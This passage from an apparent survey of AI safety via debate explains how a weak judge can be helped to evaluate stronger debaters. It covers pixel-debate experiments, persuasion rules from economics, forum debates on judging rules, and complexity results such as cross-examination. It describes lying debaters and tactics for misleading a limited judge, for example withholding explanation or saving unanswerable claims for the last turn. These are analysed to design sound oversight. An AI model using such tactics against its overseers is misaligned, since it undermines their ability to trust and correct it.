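The square root comes from the order in which the honest debater reveals digits. It starts with a digit of feature 1. On its next pass it reveals one digit each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After *n* passes it has made 1 + 2 + … + *n* claims and shown *n* digits of the first feature, *n* − 1 of the second and one of the *n*th. Each of these features can still change the answer by L/2^(*n*+1), and all the later ones together by L/2^*n*. The error is therefore at most

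L(*n* + 2) / 2^(*n*+1).

Each pass removes a large part of the remaining error but uses one more claim than the pass before it, so the number of passes grows only with the square root of the number of claims.

The appendix then simplifies this expression to L/2^*n*, which is a mistake because (*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1) is always larger than 1/2^*n*. The table compares the stated limit with the limit the proof supports after ⌊√N⌋ passes. The last column gives the best limit an honest debater can guarantee with all N claims.

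| Claims per side (N) | Limit stated in Proposition 13 | Limit the proof supports | Best possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 L | 0.75 L | 0.75 L |
| 4 | 0.25 L | 0.50 L | 0.44 L |
| 9 | 0.125 L | 0.31 L | 0.22 L |
| 16 | 0.0625 L | 0.19 L | 0.10 L |

The case of one claim shows why the stated limit is too low. Suppose every feature is 0, so the correct answer is 0, but the judge expects each feature to be near the top of its remaining range. The honest debater's best claim is the first digit of feature 1, which lowers that feature's possible contribution from L/2 to L/4. The other features could still contribute L/2 in total. If the opponent uses its claim on a feature that hardly matters, the judge's estimate stays near 0.75 L.

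The stated limit on the error does hold above about fifty claims per side, because by then the honest debater has had time for enough extra passes. At any cap, the corrected version supports the main point that the error shrinks steadily as the cap rises. With the exclusive-or, by contrast, the error stays the same until the last fact is revealed. Kovařík and Carey say the particular weights don't matter as long as they can be turned into a limit on the error. They leave open which real debates have weights like these.

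### The pixel experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for their pixel debates. They trained the judge, a small neural network, to identify a digit from the position and brightness of four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. They then froze the judge, because training it alongside the debaters would have required true labels, which would not be available in a real debate.

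The debaters could also reveal only non-black pixels, and they chose each one by testing 10,000 possible continuations on the judge. When the liar had to commit to a false digit, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about each image. Under these conditions, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Those comparisons change both how the pixels are chosen and how many digits the judge considers. With random pixels, the judge had to pick from ten digits, while in the debate it compared only the two the debaters had named. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the judge still picked from all ten. Accuracy then rose from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. Having the debaters choose the pixels thus accounts for about half of the earlier six-pixel gain and a third of the four-pixel gain.

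In their account of the experiment, Irving and colleagues explain the gain by saying that an image is likelier to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In terms of log-odds, the honest side had the strongest few facts, and so the tight cap worked in its favour. (The comparison is loose, because neighbouring pixels are not independent.)

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The best evidence against an 8 would be a black spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. Irving and colleagues think this may explain the pattern. If so, the honest side lost some of these games because the rules banned its strongest evidence, and a higher cap would have fixed only part of the problem.

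The experiment isolates the effect of choosing facts under a cap. The debaters could not lie about pixels, they searched for good moves far more thoroughly than a person could, and the experimenters knew every answer. But the debaters could not use a pixel to rebut another pixel or expose a flaw in an argument, and the judge had no prior opinions to overcome.

The debaters' advantage was also limited to seeing more than the judge, and they didn't need to reason better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from a judge leaves its reasoning ability intact. It also reports that when language-model debaters have no hidden information to share, debate does no significantly better than just asking the weak judge. The pixel game therefore tested debate under the more favourable condition, in which the debaters have information the judge lacks.

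### Later experiments with images

Kovařík and Carey mention a 2019 follow-up in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. Much of the later work on images instead aims to explain a classifier's decisions. For example, in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) have two agents argue for and against a classifier's output. They check whether the exchange reflects what the classifier did, but not whether the side arguing for the truth wins.

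*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is the closest successor to the pixel game. A classifier called Arthur receives at most *k* pixels of an image, chosen either by Merlin, which tries to make Arthur name the right digit, or by Morgana, which tries to make it name a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the pixels, and it can answer "Don't know!". The experimenters measure how often Merlin and Morgana each succeed, and use the two rates to calculate a minimum for how reliably Merlin's pixels indicate the digit.

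Wäldchen and colleagues tried this on images of 2s and 4s, and on images of 6s and 9s. The calculated minimum was close to the reliability they measured directly when *k* was larger, but far below it when *k* was very small. One reason was that Arthur tended to give up on one digit while staying accurate on the other, so an average over both would have hidden part of the problem. The method relies on a measure of how unevenly features cluster in the two classes, rather than on pixels being independent, but the researchers can't yet check whether that measure is small for a real collection of images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the framework from raw inputs to encoded concepts.

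Wäldchen and colleagues also show that a debate can be perfectly accurate even when the facts revealed in it are worthless as evidence. In their example, each item is a pair of neighbouring numbers, and each number appears in one item of each class. The number 3, for instance, appears in the pair (3, 4) in one class and the pair (2, 3) in the other, so seeing a 3 is not in itself evidence for either class. But if the honest debater always reveals the smaller number and the judge relies on this, a 3 must come from the pair (3, 4). The liar can't interfere, because revealing the other number only completes the pair. The judge has learned the honest debater's rule for choosing numbers, which the frozen judge of 2018 couldn't have done because it had trained only on random pixels.

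*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested a natural-language version of the game. Two models that could see an image debated a question about it, and a text-only model judged. The two debaters argued only over questions they had answered differently, and each defended its own answer. On those questions, the study's four models were right 31% to 55% of the time on their own. The judge's accuracy was 59% to 61% with debate, compared with 47% to 60% with consultancy. The difference was smallest for the strongest model, at 60.5% with debate and 59.9% with consultancy.

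This judge was weaker than the debaters only because it could not see the image. It had 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), while each debater had about 7 billion. It relied on the debaters' descriptions of the image, which, unlike revealed pixels, could be wrong. Every debate lasted two rounds because the debaters could not process much more text, so the experiment did not test whether a third round would have helped.

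## How a judge should read a capped debate

A judge can learn much more from the same number of claims by considering how the debaters chose their facts, which the judge in a feature debate does not do. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) measured the difference in a small model in *Debates and Decisions*. They treat the judge's way of reading a debate as something to design, and call it a persuasion rule. The rule turns the arguments heard into a verdict, and the debaters know it in advance.

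The model has five facts. Each is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. The judge wants to side with whoever has at least three facts in their favour. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, and each may present only facts that help their own side. The judge can take in only two facts.

For example, five mechanics have each written a report for or against buying a used car. Nora wants the car and Sam doesn't. Their mother wants to follow the majority of the reports, but she has time to read only two. If she could read three, she could ask Nora for three favourable reports and would always follow the majority, because Nora can produce three exactly when the majority favours the car.

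### Two reports from one side

Suppose only Nora speaks, and her mother buys the car if Nora shows any two favourable reports. Nora succeeds when she has three or more, as she should, but she also succeeds when she has exactly two. Her mother therefore makes the wrong decision in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of reports.

Her mother can do better by insisting on certain pairs. In an earlier draft of *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) arrange the five facts in a circle and accept only neighbouring pairs. Any three facts on a circle of five include two neighbours, so Nora still wins whenever she should. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two reports and they are neighbours, which happens in 5 combinations.

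The best rule for a single speaker makes 4 mistakes. Their mother divides the reports into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and asks Nora for two favourable reports from the same group. If Nora has three favourable reports, at least two must be in the same group, so she wins. She wins wrongly if her only favourable reports are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

The minimum is four mistakes. Each pair that the mother accepts causes one mistake, when Nora has only that pair. Each pair also appears in three of the ten combinations with exactly three favourable reports, so three accepted pairs cover at most nine of those ten. That leaves at least one more mistake, for a total of at least four. Accepting fewer pairs gives a higher total, and accepting four or more causes at least four mistakes from the pairs alone.

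Choosing the right arguments to ask for matters more when the cap is tight. Chevaleyre and Maudet, in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, study a single speaker with many more facts. With 21 facts, a judge who accepts any three arguments is wrong almost exactly half the time, since nearly every losing speaker can find three. If the judge instead divides the facts into seven groups of three and asks for one complete group, the error falls to about 27%. (Chevaleyre and Maudet report 21% from a preliminary experiment, but counting the combinations exactly gives the higher figure.)

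Asking for more evidence can also make a judge less accurate. If the judge will accept only one particular set of arguments, the best set contains a single argument. With 20 facts, requiring that one argument gives an error of about 40%. Requiring more arguments pushes the error towards 50%, because even a speaker with a large majority of the facts on their side will often lack one of the required arguments.

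### Letting the other side reply

The mother could instead read one report from each child. If she takes both at face value, she learns almost nothing. In 30 of the 32 combinations, each child has at least one helpful report, so she sees one report for and one against and has to guess. She can expect 15 mistakes.

If the children choose their reports simultaneously, the best rule brings the expected number of mistakes down to 5. One such rule uses the circle again: Sam wins if his report is next to Nora's, and otherwise Nora wins. Suppose Nora has only reports 1 and 2. Sam can beat report 1 with report 5 and report 2 with report 3, but he has to choose before he knows which one she will show. Both children can only guess, so the wrong child wins half the time. This happens in ten combinations, which gives five expected mistakes.

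Sam doesn't have to guess if Nora goes first. Glazer and Rubinstein give the following rule for a debate in turns.

| Nora opens with report | Sam wins only if he answers with report | Nora is sure to win with this opening if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Suppose Nora opens with report 2 and Sam shows neither report 3 nor report 5. Either would have won him the debate if it had been unfavourable to the car, so both must be favourable. Their mother has read at most two reports but knows that three are favourable. If only Nora spoke, their mother could learn at most two facts from two reports.

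This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. Openings 1 and 3 each have only one winning answer, so each establishes only two favourable reports. Nora therefore wins when she should lose if she has only reports 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4. She loses when she should win if she has exactly 1, 3 and 5, because Sam can answer report 1 with report 2, and report 3 or 5 with report 4.

No rule for a debate of this kind makes fewer than 3. Each opening wins for Nora if she has that report and every report that would beat it.

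- A set of one report means that Sam has no winning answer to that opening. It causes five mistakes, because Nora can win with that report alone or with only one other.
- A set of two causes one mistake, but lets Nora win in three of the ten combinations where she has exactly three reports.
- A set of three causes no mistakes, but lets her win in only one of those ten.

Nora has five openings, so there are at most five sets. If all five contain three reports, she wins in only five of the ten combinations and the rule makes five mistakes. If one set contains two reports instead, the minimum is four mistakes, with one from that set and three from combinations that no set covers. If two sets contain two reports, the minimum is three mistakes. Three or more two-report sets cause at least three mistakes by themselves.

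| How the judge uses two reports | Expected mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|
| One from each side, at face value | 15 |
| Any two from one side | 10 |
| Two from one side, neighbours on a circle | 5 |
| Two from one side, both from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} | 4 |
| One from each side at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One from each side in turn, best rule | 3 |

Taking turns can also favour a side for reasons other than truth. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, describes a model by Levy and Razin in which two advocates spend effort to win a listener's attention. The listener has two slots. The simple proposal takes one slot to explain, and the complicated proposal takes both. The simple proposal always wins when the advocates compete for the slots one at a time, but wins three times in four when they compete for both at once. When the slots are contested in turn,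 an advocate of the complicated proposal who had won the first would have to spend so much effort on the second that it would cancel the expected gain, so there is no point in competing for the first. Neither proposal is correct in this model, but if the truth takes longer to explain than the error, the same effect would work against the honest side.

### Why a reply can beat one argument and not another

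In the table for debates in turns, report 3 beats report 2 but not report 1, even though the reports are equally informative and unrelated to each other. The outcomes differ because of what else Sam could have said. If he answers report 1 with report 3, he has passed over report 2, which would have won, so his mother can infer that report 2 favours the car.

It also follows that neither of two arguments may beat the other. Report 3 fails as an answer to report 1, and report 1 fails as an answer to report 3, so whichever of them Nora opens with, she wins against the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has a pair like this. There are ten pairs of reports, and a rule with only three mistakes can have at most eight winning replies, so at least two pairs have none in either direction. (Their published proof counts the pairs in a way that doesn't fit their own table, but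 the conclusion holds.)

They suspected that people already reason this way, and surveyed students at Tel Aviv University. The students imagined arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just shown that it had worsened in Bangkok, and the students had time to answer with only one of Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

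Those students may have believed that neighbouring cities have similar schools. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore asked 58 others about two television channels, which an expert had reported on separately for each weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday, and the students could answer with Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% chose Wednesday. In a later note in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, students had to reply to praise for the musician at the far left of a band. About 66% preferred to criticise the musician next to him rather than the one fourth from the left. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one.

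These surveys are small and come from one university, and Glazer and Rubinstein say more experiments are needed. The students chose arguments rather than judging debates, so their answers show what they expected to be persuasive. Some may have thought a nearby example was more relevant.

A preference for close replies is also a poor guide to the truth. If the five facts lie in a line and the second speaker must answer with a neighbouring fact, the judge makes at least 5 mistakes, compared with 3 under the table. In the capitals example, the judge makes 7 mistakes if a Far Eastern city must be answered with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. Glazer and Rubinstein think people don't use rules like the table because nobody could state them in ordinary language. If the judge can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the rest, hearing two arguments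 from one speaker is better than hearing both sides, because the judge makes only 4 mistakes by asking that speaker for two cities from the same group.

### What silence tells the judge

The inference from a missing reply is a version of an argument in economics called unravelling. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, and each seller can either show the certificate or keep quiet. If buyers assume that a car whose certificate isn't shown is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or higher will show theirs. The remaining cars then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 gain by showing theirs. This continues until only sellers with a score of 1 keep quiet, so a buyer who assumes the worst about a missing certificate will be right.

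Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker needs competition between parties to learn all the facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what each party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, they found that competition generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Feature debate with a generous cap is such an exception, since even its naive judge gets the right answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result for several parties as saying that all the facts are revealed if, in every possible situation, at least one party wants the truth known. A zero-sum debate meets this condition because any mistake that helps one debater hurts the other.

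Unravelling works only if anyone with good evidence has room to show it. With a cap, the judge can draw a conclusion from silence only when a debater stops before reaching the cap. If Nora may show two reports and shows one, her mother can conclude that she has no other good one. If she shows two, her silence about the other three may only mean she has run out of room.

Suppose Nora shows two favourable reports, and her choice of which two gives no further information. A judge who ignores selection treats the other three as coin flips and gives the car a 7 in 8 chance of having majority support. A sceptical judge knows that Nora would have shown two favourable reports in any of the 26 combinations where she has at least two. The majority favours the car in 16 of them, so the correct probability is 62%. Scepticism corrects the overconfidence, but their mother still can't tell whether a speaker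 has two good reports or five, and if she buys the car in all 26 combinations, she will be wrong in the other 10.

A judge can again learn from what a debater leaves out if she says in advance which evidence she expects to see first. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker has many equally good signals and may show only one. Under the best rule, the listener puts the signals in order and, when shown one, assumes that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. In the car example with a cap of one, the car has a 69% chance of majority support if Nora shows report 1, 50% if she shows report 2 and 25% if she shows report 3. Nora does best to show the earliest favourable report she has, which is what her mother assumes. Her mother makes 10 mistakes if she buys only when Nora shows report 1, compared with 15 if she accepts any report.

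This approach requires the judge to know which facts a debater could have presented. A judge who hasn't read the long document under debate won't know which passages the debaters left out. A debater may also omit a fact because they don't know it. In a 1994 model by Shin, which Glazer and Rubinstein also summarise, each side receives each piece of evidence only with some probability, and in one equilibrium each side reports only the evidence that favours it. In the short-story debates run by Michael and colleagues, a judge who treated every omission as an admission would sometimes have punished the honest side for an oversight.

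### A judge who can check one fact

A later model, in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), caps the judge's own checking. A single speaker can say anything, true or false, and the listener can then verify at most one fact. In one example, an employer has time to call only one of an applicant's two former employers.

In another example there are three facts, and the listener should agree if at least two are favourable. In the car example, this means there are only three mechanics. Nora names two who she says recommended the car, and her mother tosses a coin to decide which of them to phone. If that mechanic confirms the recommendation, her mother buys the car. Nora always succeeds when at least two reports are favourable. When exactly one is, she names that mechanic and one other, and her mother wrongly buys the car half the time. Exactly one report is favourable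 in three of the eight possible combinations, so the rule makes 1.5 expected mistakes across the eight.

No rule can do better. Suppose mechanics 1 and 2 both liked the car. Whatever Nora says, if her mother responds by phoning mechanic 1, Nora could have said the same thing and passed the same check with only mechanic 1 on her side. The same is true of mechanic 2. The chances of a mistake in these three combinations must therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three combinations form an L when drawn on a grid. There are three such groups, and each combination with one favourable report belongs to two of them, so the chances of a mistake across all the combinations add up to at least 1.5. Without the coin toss, the best rule makes 2 mistakes, because Nora knows in advance which claim her mother will check.

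With two facts, a judge who can check one claim can keep the chance of a mistake to 1/3 or less by choosing the better of two strategies. If the request is justified with probability *d*, refusing everything gives an error of *d*, and checking one of the speaker's claims at random gives an error of at most (1 − *d*)/2. This bound assumes that the check is reliable, which it was not in the experiment on debates about invented countries.

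### Whether the judge will keep to the rule

A persuasion rule works only if the debaters expect the judge to follow it. After the debate, a judge who has worked out the debaters' strategies might conclude that the rule gives the wrong verdict and want to abandon it. If the debaters expect this, they will argue differently, and the error counts will no longer apply. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Glazer and Rubinstein again have the listener announce a rule and commit to it before the speaker acts.

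They reply that, in the debate in turns, the judge would choose to follow the table anyway. Suppose Nora opens with an argument that Sam can't beat, if she has one, and otherwise with her lowest-numbered report. Sam gives a winning answer if he has one, and otherwise his lowest-numbered report.

Say Nora opens with report 1 and Sam answers with report 3. He must lack report 2, so reports 1 and 2 favour the car, report 3 doesn't, and the other two are unknown. The majority favours the car in three of the four remaining combinations, so according to the table their mother should buy. If Sam answers with report 2 instead, Nora must have had no winning opening. Five combinations remain, and the majority favours the car in only one, so according to the table their mother shouldn't buy. In both cases their mother would make the same decision without any commitment.

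The table is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others at every point in the game, given what that player believes. But a sequential equilibrium puts few limits on what the judge believes after a move that should never happen. If Nora opens with report 3 and Sam answers with report 5, their choices would lead their mother to contradictory conclusions, so Glazer and Rubinstein have to assign her a belief that supports the table.

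The same game has other equilibria. In one that they call particularly natural, Nora shows her first favourable report and Sam answers with his first favourable report after hers. Their mother assumes that any report one of them skipped favours the other, and then counts. This leads to 7 mistakes. For example, if Nora has only reports 1 and 2, she shows report 1 and Sam answers with report 3. Their mother correctly infers that report 2 favours the car, counts two against one, and buys it, although reports 4 and 5 are unfavourable. The equilibrium argument shows that a judge can keep to the good rule without a binding promise, but not that people would arrive at it on their own. A public announcement would help by telling everyone which rule to expect.

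In their 2004 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein prove a more general result for a speaker and a listener who can check one of two facts. There is always an optimal rule that the listener would willingly follow and that needs no randomness beyond a fair coin. They don't regard this willingness as essential, since a listener may also keep to a rule to protect a reputation. A frozen model acting as judge, like the classifier in the 2018 pixel experiment, cannot change its rule after hearing the debate, but the rule it learned in training may be far from the best one.

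### Concessions and lists

The minimum of three mistakes also depends on what the debaters may do. Glazer and Rubinstein show that it falls to zero with the same limit of two reports if the first speaker may present evidence against their own side.

The reports again form a circle. If Nora shows a favourable report, Sam has to answer with one of the next two reports around the circle. If she shows an unfavourable one, he has to answer with the report just before it or one of the two just after it. Suppose Nora has three favourable reports, 1, 3 and 4. She wins by conceding report 2, which recommends against buying the car. Sam has to answer with 1, 3 or 4, and he has none of them. Every combination of three favourable reports gives Nora either an argument or a concession that Sam can't answer, and no combination of two does. The judge has to understand that a concession can be a winning move,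 which few people would expect.

A second method also makes no mistakes and is easier to follow. Nora names three reports she says are favourable, and Sam wins if he can show that one of them isn't. If three reports are favourable, she can name those and he can't refute her, but if fewer are, at least one report on her list must be unfavourable. Their mother reads at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this method aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate, and here Nora asserts three facts at once without giving evidence for any of them.

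## Claims that stand for many other claims

When Nora names three favourable reports, she makes one claim that stands for three. This approach would also solve her problem in the inspection example, where she needed five claims and had only two. She would claim that all five components are sound, Sam would have to name one that isn't, and their mother would look at that component. Nora would use only one claim, even if the car had fifty components.

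Feature debate bans high-level claims, which stand for many other claims. Kovařík and Carey illustrate them with the game in which the judge sees one pixel of a picture of a cat or a dog. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says it is a collar on an otherwise white cat, and adds that a particular pixel inside the supposed ear is white. The first replies that the pixel is brown. The judge looks at that pixel and learns which debater was wrong.

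Each claim also commits the debater to it, so one who has called the ear brown can't later explain away a brown pixel as a shadow on white fur. The debate continues until someone makes a claim that contradicts their own answer or an earlier commitment, or that is specific enough for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey expect the side describing what is really there to stay consistent more easily. They also note that a format needs explicit rules for how each new argument changes a debater's commitments.

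### One path through the tree

A high-level claim rests on other claims, which may rest on others. If every claim rests on ten more and the tree is six levels deep, the bottom level has a million facts. The opponent picks one of the ten claims at each level, so six choices lead to a single fact.

In the simplest case, a claim is true if all the claims beneath it are true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as the classic debate strategy. If the main claim is false, at least one of the ten below it must be false, and so on down to a false fact. An opponent who can recognise the false claim at each level will always reach that false fact. If every claim in the tree is true, the opponent will reach a true fact whichever claims it picks.

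Irving and colleagues show this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The table shows a small case, where there are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) but Alice says there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
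|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 (she says 7) | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 (she says 3) | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 (she says 2) | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 (she says 1) | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to the total she gave, so if the total is false, one of the counts must be false too. If she had said six, Bob could have disputed any range and found no error.

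Each extra round doubles the range the debaters can cover. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, 20 for about a million and 100 for about 10³⁰. If the format allows only ten rounds for a million numbers, the debaters stop at a range of about a thousand, and the judge has to count the primes in it or guess. If Alice instead divided the range into 1,024 parts each turn, two rounds would be enough for the million. But her statements would be far longer, and the judge would have to check that 1,024 figures add up. A generous word limit can therefore make up for a tight limit on turns, and vice versa.

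Debaters can treat a long sequential argument the same way. Alice states what she has established by the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Narrowing a million-step proof to a single step takes 20 such choices.

### One flaw loses

A short debate can settle a large question only if whoever loses the dispute over one part loses the whole debate. Once the judge finds that 15 isn't prime, Alice has to lose the debate about the total, even though the judge still doesn't know the total. She also can't recover by making a new argument. In the holiday debate, Irving and colleagues would have Alice lose if she answered Bob's case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bali was already better than Alaska.

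In competitive debating, judges usually let a point stand if the other team doesn't answer it, so speakers make many points, sometimes talking very fast to fit them in. A point that takes ten seconds to make may take a minute to answer. Under the one-flaw rule, by contrast, each additional point gives the opponent another claim to try to disprove. If Sam claims that the car has ten faults, Nora picks the one she can disprove and ignores the other nine.

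In the AI Alignment Forum post *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) considers several possible judging rules and finds problems with all of them. The competitive rule rewards whoever speaks last. A judge who just picks the more likely answer doesn't reliably punish lies, because catching one debater in a false statement is little evidence that the other's answer is right.

Even under a rule that the first debater to say something false loses, a debater can reduce their risk by explaining less, because only a statement can contain a flaw. Suppose the question is what a long list of numbers adds up to, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One debater says only that the total is 92. The other says it is 91 and gives a subtotal for each half of the list. The first calls this a lie but declines to say where the mistake is.

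Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, replied to abramdemski that a debater who gives reasons should beat one who neither gives reasons nor challenges their opponent's. He also described the rule that OpenAI's debate experiments used at the end of 2019. If the debaters have T + 1 rounds for a question and disagree about an underlying claim, they debate that claim for T rounds, and the judge decides the debate on that claim alone. Under a revised rule, not yet published when he wrote, the debaters returned to the original question afterwards, but whoever had defended an untenable claim was penalized.

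A debater who must establish several conditions isn't at a disadvantage if the opponent has to choose one to attack and can't return to the others after losing. Suppose a time traveller wants to persuade people in 1800 that he played a video game this morning. He has to show both that such a thing is possible and that he did it, while his opponent has to defeat only one of these claims. But since the opponent gets only one choice, the debate has the same length whether there are two conditions or two hundred, and a truthful traveller can defend whichever one the opponent picks. His audience only has to find his account of electricity more plausible than the denial, even if they don't understand electricity.

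This answer is convincing as long as the judge decides each dispute correctly. But if the judge sometimes errs, extra conditions hurt, because the opponent will attack whichever one the judge finds hardest to believe. An impatient judge causes a similar problem by stopping before the traveller has finished explaining.

### What an unchallenged claim is worth

The debaters follow one path through the tree of claims and leave most claims unchallenged, so the judge has to decide how much to believe them. Christiano says this should depend on how much of the debate remains. If no time is left, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters have said. If there were N + 1 rounds and nobody challenged anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N.

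Suppose Alice gives a total for 16 numbers and Bob doesn't challenge it, though he has three challenges left. If the total were wrong, he could trace the error from 16 numbers to eight, then four, then two, which the judge can add. His silence is therefore good evidence that she is right. With only two challenges left, he might not challenge even a wrong total, because the dispute would end at four numbers, which is more than the judge can add. In general, N challenges are enough for a list of 2ᴺ⁺¹ numbers, so a list of 1,024 needs nine.

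Christiano says the assumption will be false early in training, when debaters often miss each other's errors. Even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He says researchers still don't know what to conclude when two competing answers would both survive N rounds, but he hopes the conclusions become stronger as N grows.

Debaters who know when the debate will end can also save an indefensible claim for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. One suggestion in the forum discussion is to end debates at random, so that every claim faces the same chance of a reply. Under Christiano's approach, the judge gives little weight to a last-minute claim. If a debater finishes with "X because Y and Z", the judge should accept it only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident.

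### How rounds extend what a judge can decide

To measure what extra rounds add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions the program can settle if the debaters play optimally.

| Statements before the verdict | What happens | Questions the judge can settle |
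|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out the answer alone | P |
| One | An AI system shows a solution and the judge checks it | NP |
| Two | A second system may also reply with an objection | Second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| A fixed number, n | The systems take turns | Level n of the hierarchy |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | The systems take turns | PSPACE |

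A judge who checks an answer directly can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as a sudoku. Debate with enough rounds lets the judge settle questions in PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns.

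Most complexity theorists believe that each level of the hierarchy contains questions that the level below doesn't, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any fixed cap on rounds excludes some questions that the judge could settle with one more round. Irving and colleagues present all this as an analogy, and don't expect machine-learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Reading 23 bits of a million

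In these games the judge reads the whole exchange. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of it the judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits of the question and transcript that the judge must read for the honest side to win, whatever the other side does.

A calculation can be described as a circuit, a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule, such as "1 if both inputs are 1". Alice argues that the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1. Cross-examination then has three steps.

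1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own figures end in a 1, he names the output gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the value is wrong, or if the gate is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 1, Alice must either write a 1 at the end or make a mistake at an earlier gate, which Bob can point to. If the true output is 0 and she has calculated correctly, naming a gate will not help Bob.

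Identifying one gate among *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the gate's value and two inputs take three more. The judge therefore reads

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

If the hallway light in the earlier example had 2²⁰ switches, each side in a feature debate would need over a million claims. In cross-examination, Alice writes whether the number of raised switches so far is odd or even after the second switch, after the third, and so on to the end. If she has cheated, then at some switch her result changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change. Bob gives the number of that switch, and the judge checks the switch and Alice's results just before and after it. The judge reads 23 bits in total, although Alice has written about a million.

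Following a path through the circuit can cost far more. In that version, the debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to trace back, and the judge reads every choice. The number of bits is at most the number of layers in the circuit plus one. If the million gates form 1,024 layers, the judge may have to read 1,025 bits, compared with 23 in cross-examination. (The path is cheaper for a circuit with very few layers.)

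No format can do much better than 23 bits for the hallway light. A judge who reads one bit at a time, and uses what it has read to choose the next place to look, can consult at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places in ℓ readings, counting every way the debate could go. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, those places must include every one of them, because a bit the judge never reads can't affect its verdict. So ℓ must be greater than log₂(*n*). For the million switches the minimum is 21, which leaves cross-examination within two bits of the best possible. Letting the judge choose places at random barely helps, since even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits, or 17 here.

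Ordinary problems may never need many more bits than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some problem in NP required log₂(*n*) + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound proved for any explicit problem is about 5*n*, so proving a bound of 8*n* would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Their main theorem applies cross-examination to the judge's own calculation. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one step. If the calculation takes *m* gates, the judge reads log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. Debate needs only a polynomial-time judge for any question in PSPACE, so *m* is at most some fixed power of *n*, and log₂(*m*) is at most a fixed multiple of log₂(*n*).

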